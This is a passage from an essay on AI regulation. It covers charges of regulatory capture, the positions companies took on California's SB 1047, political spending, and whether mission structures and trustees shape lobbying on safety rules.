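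David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to control. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the leading companies may want rules that keep new competitors out. In September, Sacks had also argued that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

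Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down alone. The game explains why a company might still want a law first, but its excuse for waiting gets weaker as the danger it describes gets worse. Someone who believed the next model had a real chance of killing everybody shouldn't build it just because a rival might.

Some rules keep competitors out, while others help them catch up. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, Anthropic would hardly be affected, but a start-up with $10 million of revenue would have to close. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies, as California did when it applied the main duties in SB 53 only to developers with more than $500 million of yearly revenue. A waiting period holds back the most advanced models while companies further behind catch up, so a leading company that only wanted to protect its position would have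 little reason to support one.

A rule can also be both self-serving and useful, so its proposers' motives don't settle whether lawmakers should pass it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk of disaster, so a law that kept new developers out might reduce that risk while making the existing companies richer. Lawmakers would have to weigh the lower risk against the power the law would give a few companies. If the companies kept supporting a bill after Congress added strict liability or a six-month wait, that would be a better sign of their sincerity.

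### Whether mission structures lead companies to support rules

California offered a good test in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut the models down and pay for outside audits. Its supporters and opponents didn't divide by company structure:

| Company | Structure at the time | Position on SB 1047 |
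| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control and capped profits | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Google and Meta | Ordinary corporations | Opposed it |
| xAI | Had dropped its benefit status three months earlier | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it |

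The governor vetoed the bill, which would have made some of OpenAI's own safety promises binding. OpenAI had lobbied against it, even though its nonprofit had more power over the company then than it has now.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Both companies have mission structures, so their leaders' views probably explain the difference better than structure does. By late November, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which have no such structures, had joined calls for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

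Companies have also found it easiest to support rules that burden them little. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, acknowledges that the measures Anthropic had mostly promoted until then, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough", though nothing more had seemed possible. His November proposals would burden Anthropic more. Congress hasn't yet turned them into a bill, and if it does, the company might want to weaken the details.

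A mission structure could shape a company's lobbying more than it has so far. The directors of a public benefit corporation can openly support a law that would lower its profits. But neither OpenAI's safety rule nor the trustees' right to elect Anthropic directors gives a guardian direct control over lobbying. A company could require its guardian's approval before it opposes a safety bill, and publish what it tells legislators in private.

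Binding rules would make a guardian's work easier. With a charge of 1.5 on going fast, care is also more profitable, so a guardian who insists on it no longer has to fight the investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that boards calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch, and keep enough money to survive it. Few companies will do this while their rivals plan for no delay. If a law made every company wait 60 to 90 days, they would all have to budget for the wait, and could ask suppliers and lenders for terms that allowed for it.

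Regulators also need honest people inside the companies. Sharma notes that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. A law that relied on those assessments would depend on the judgment of managers who also have a product to release. Trustees or nonprofit directors could make such a law work better if they had the right to see the evidence and report their doubts directly to the regulator.
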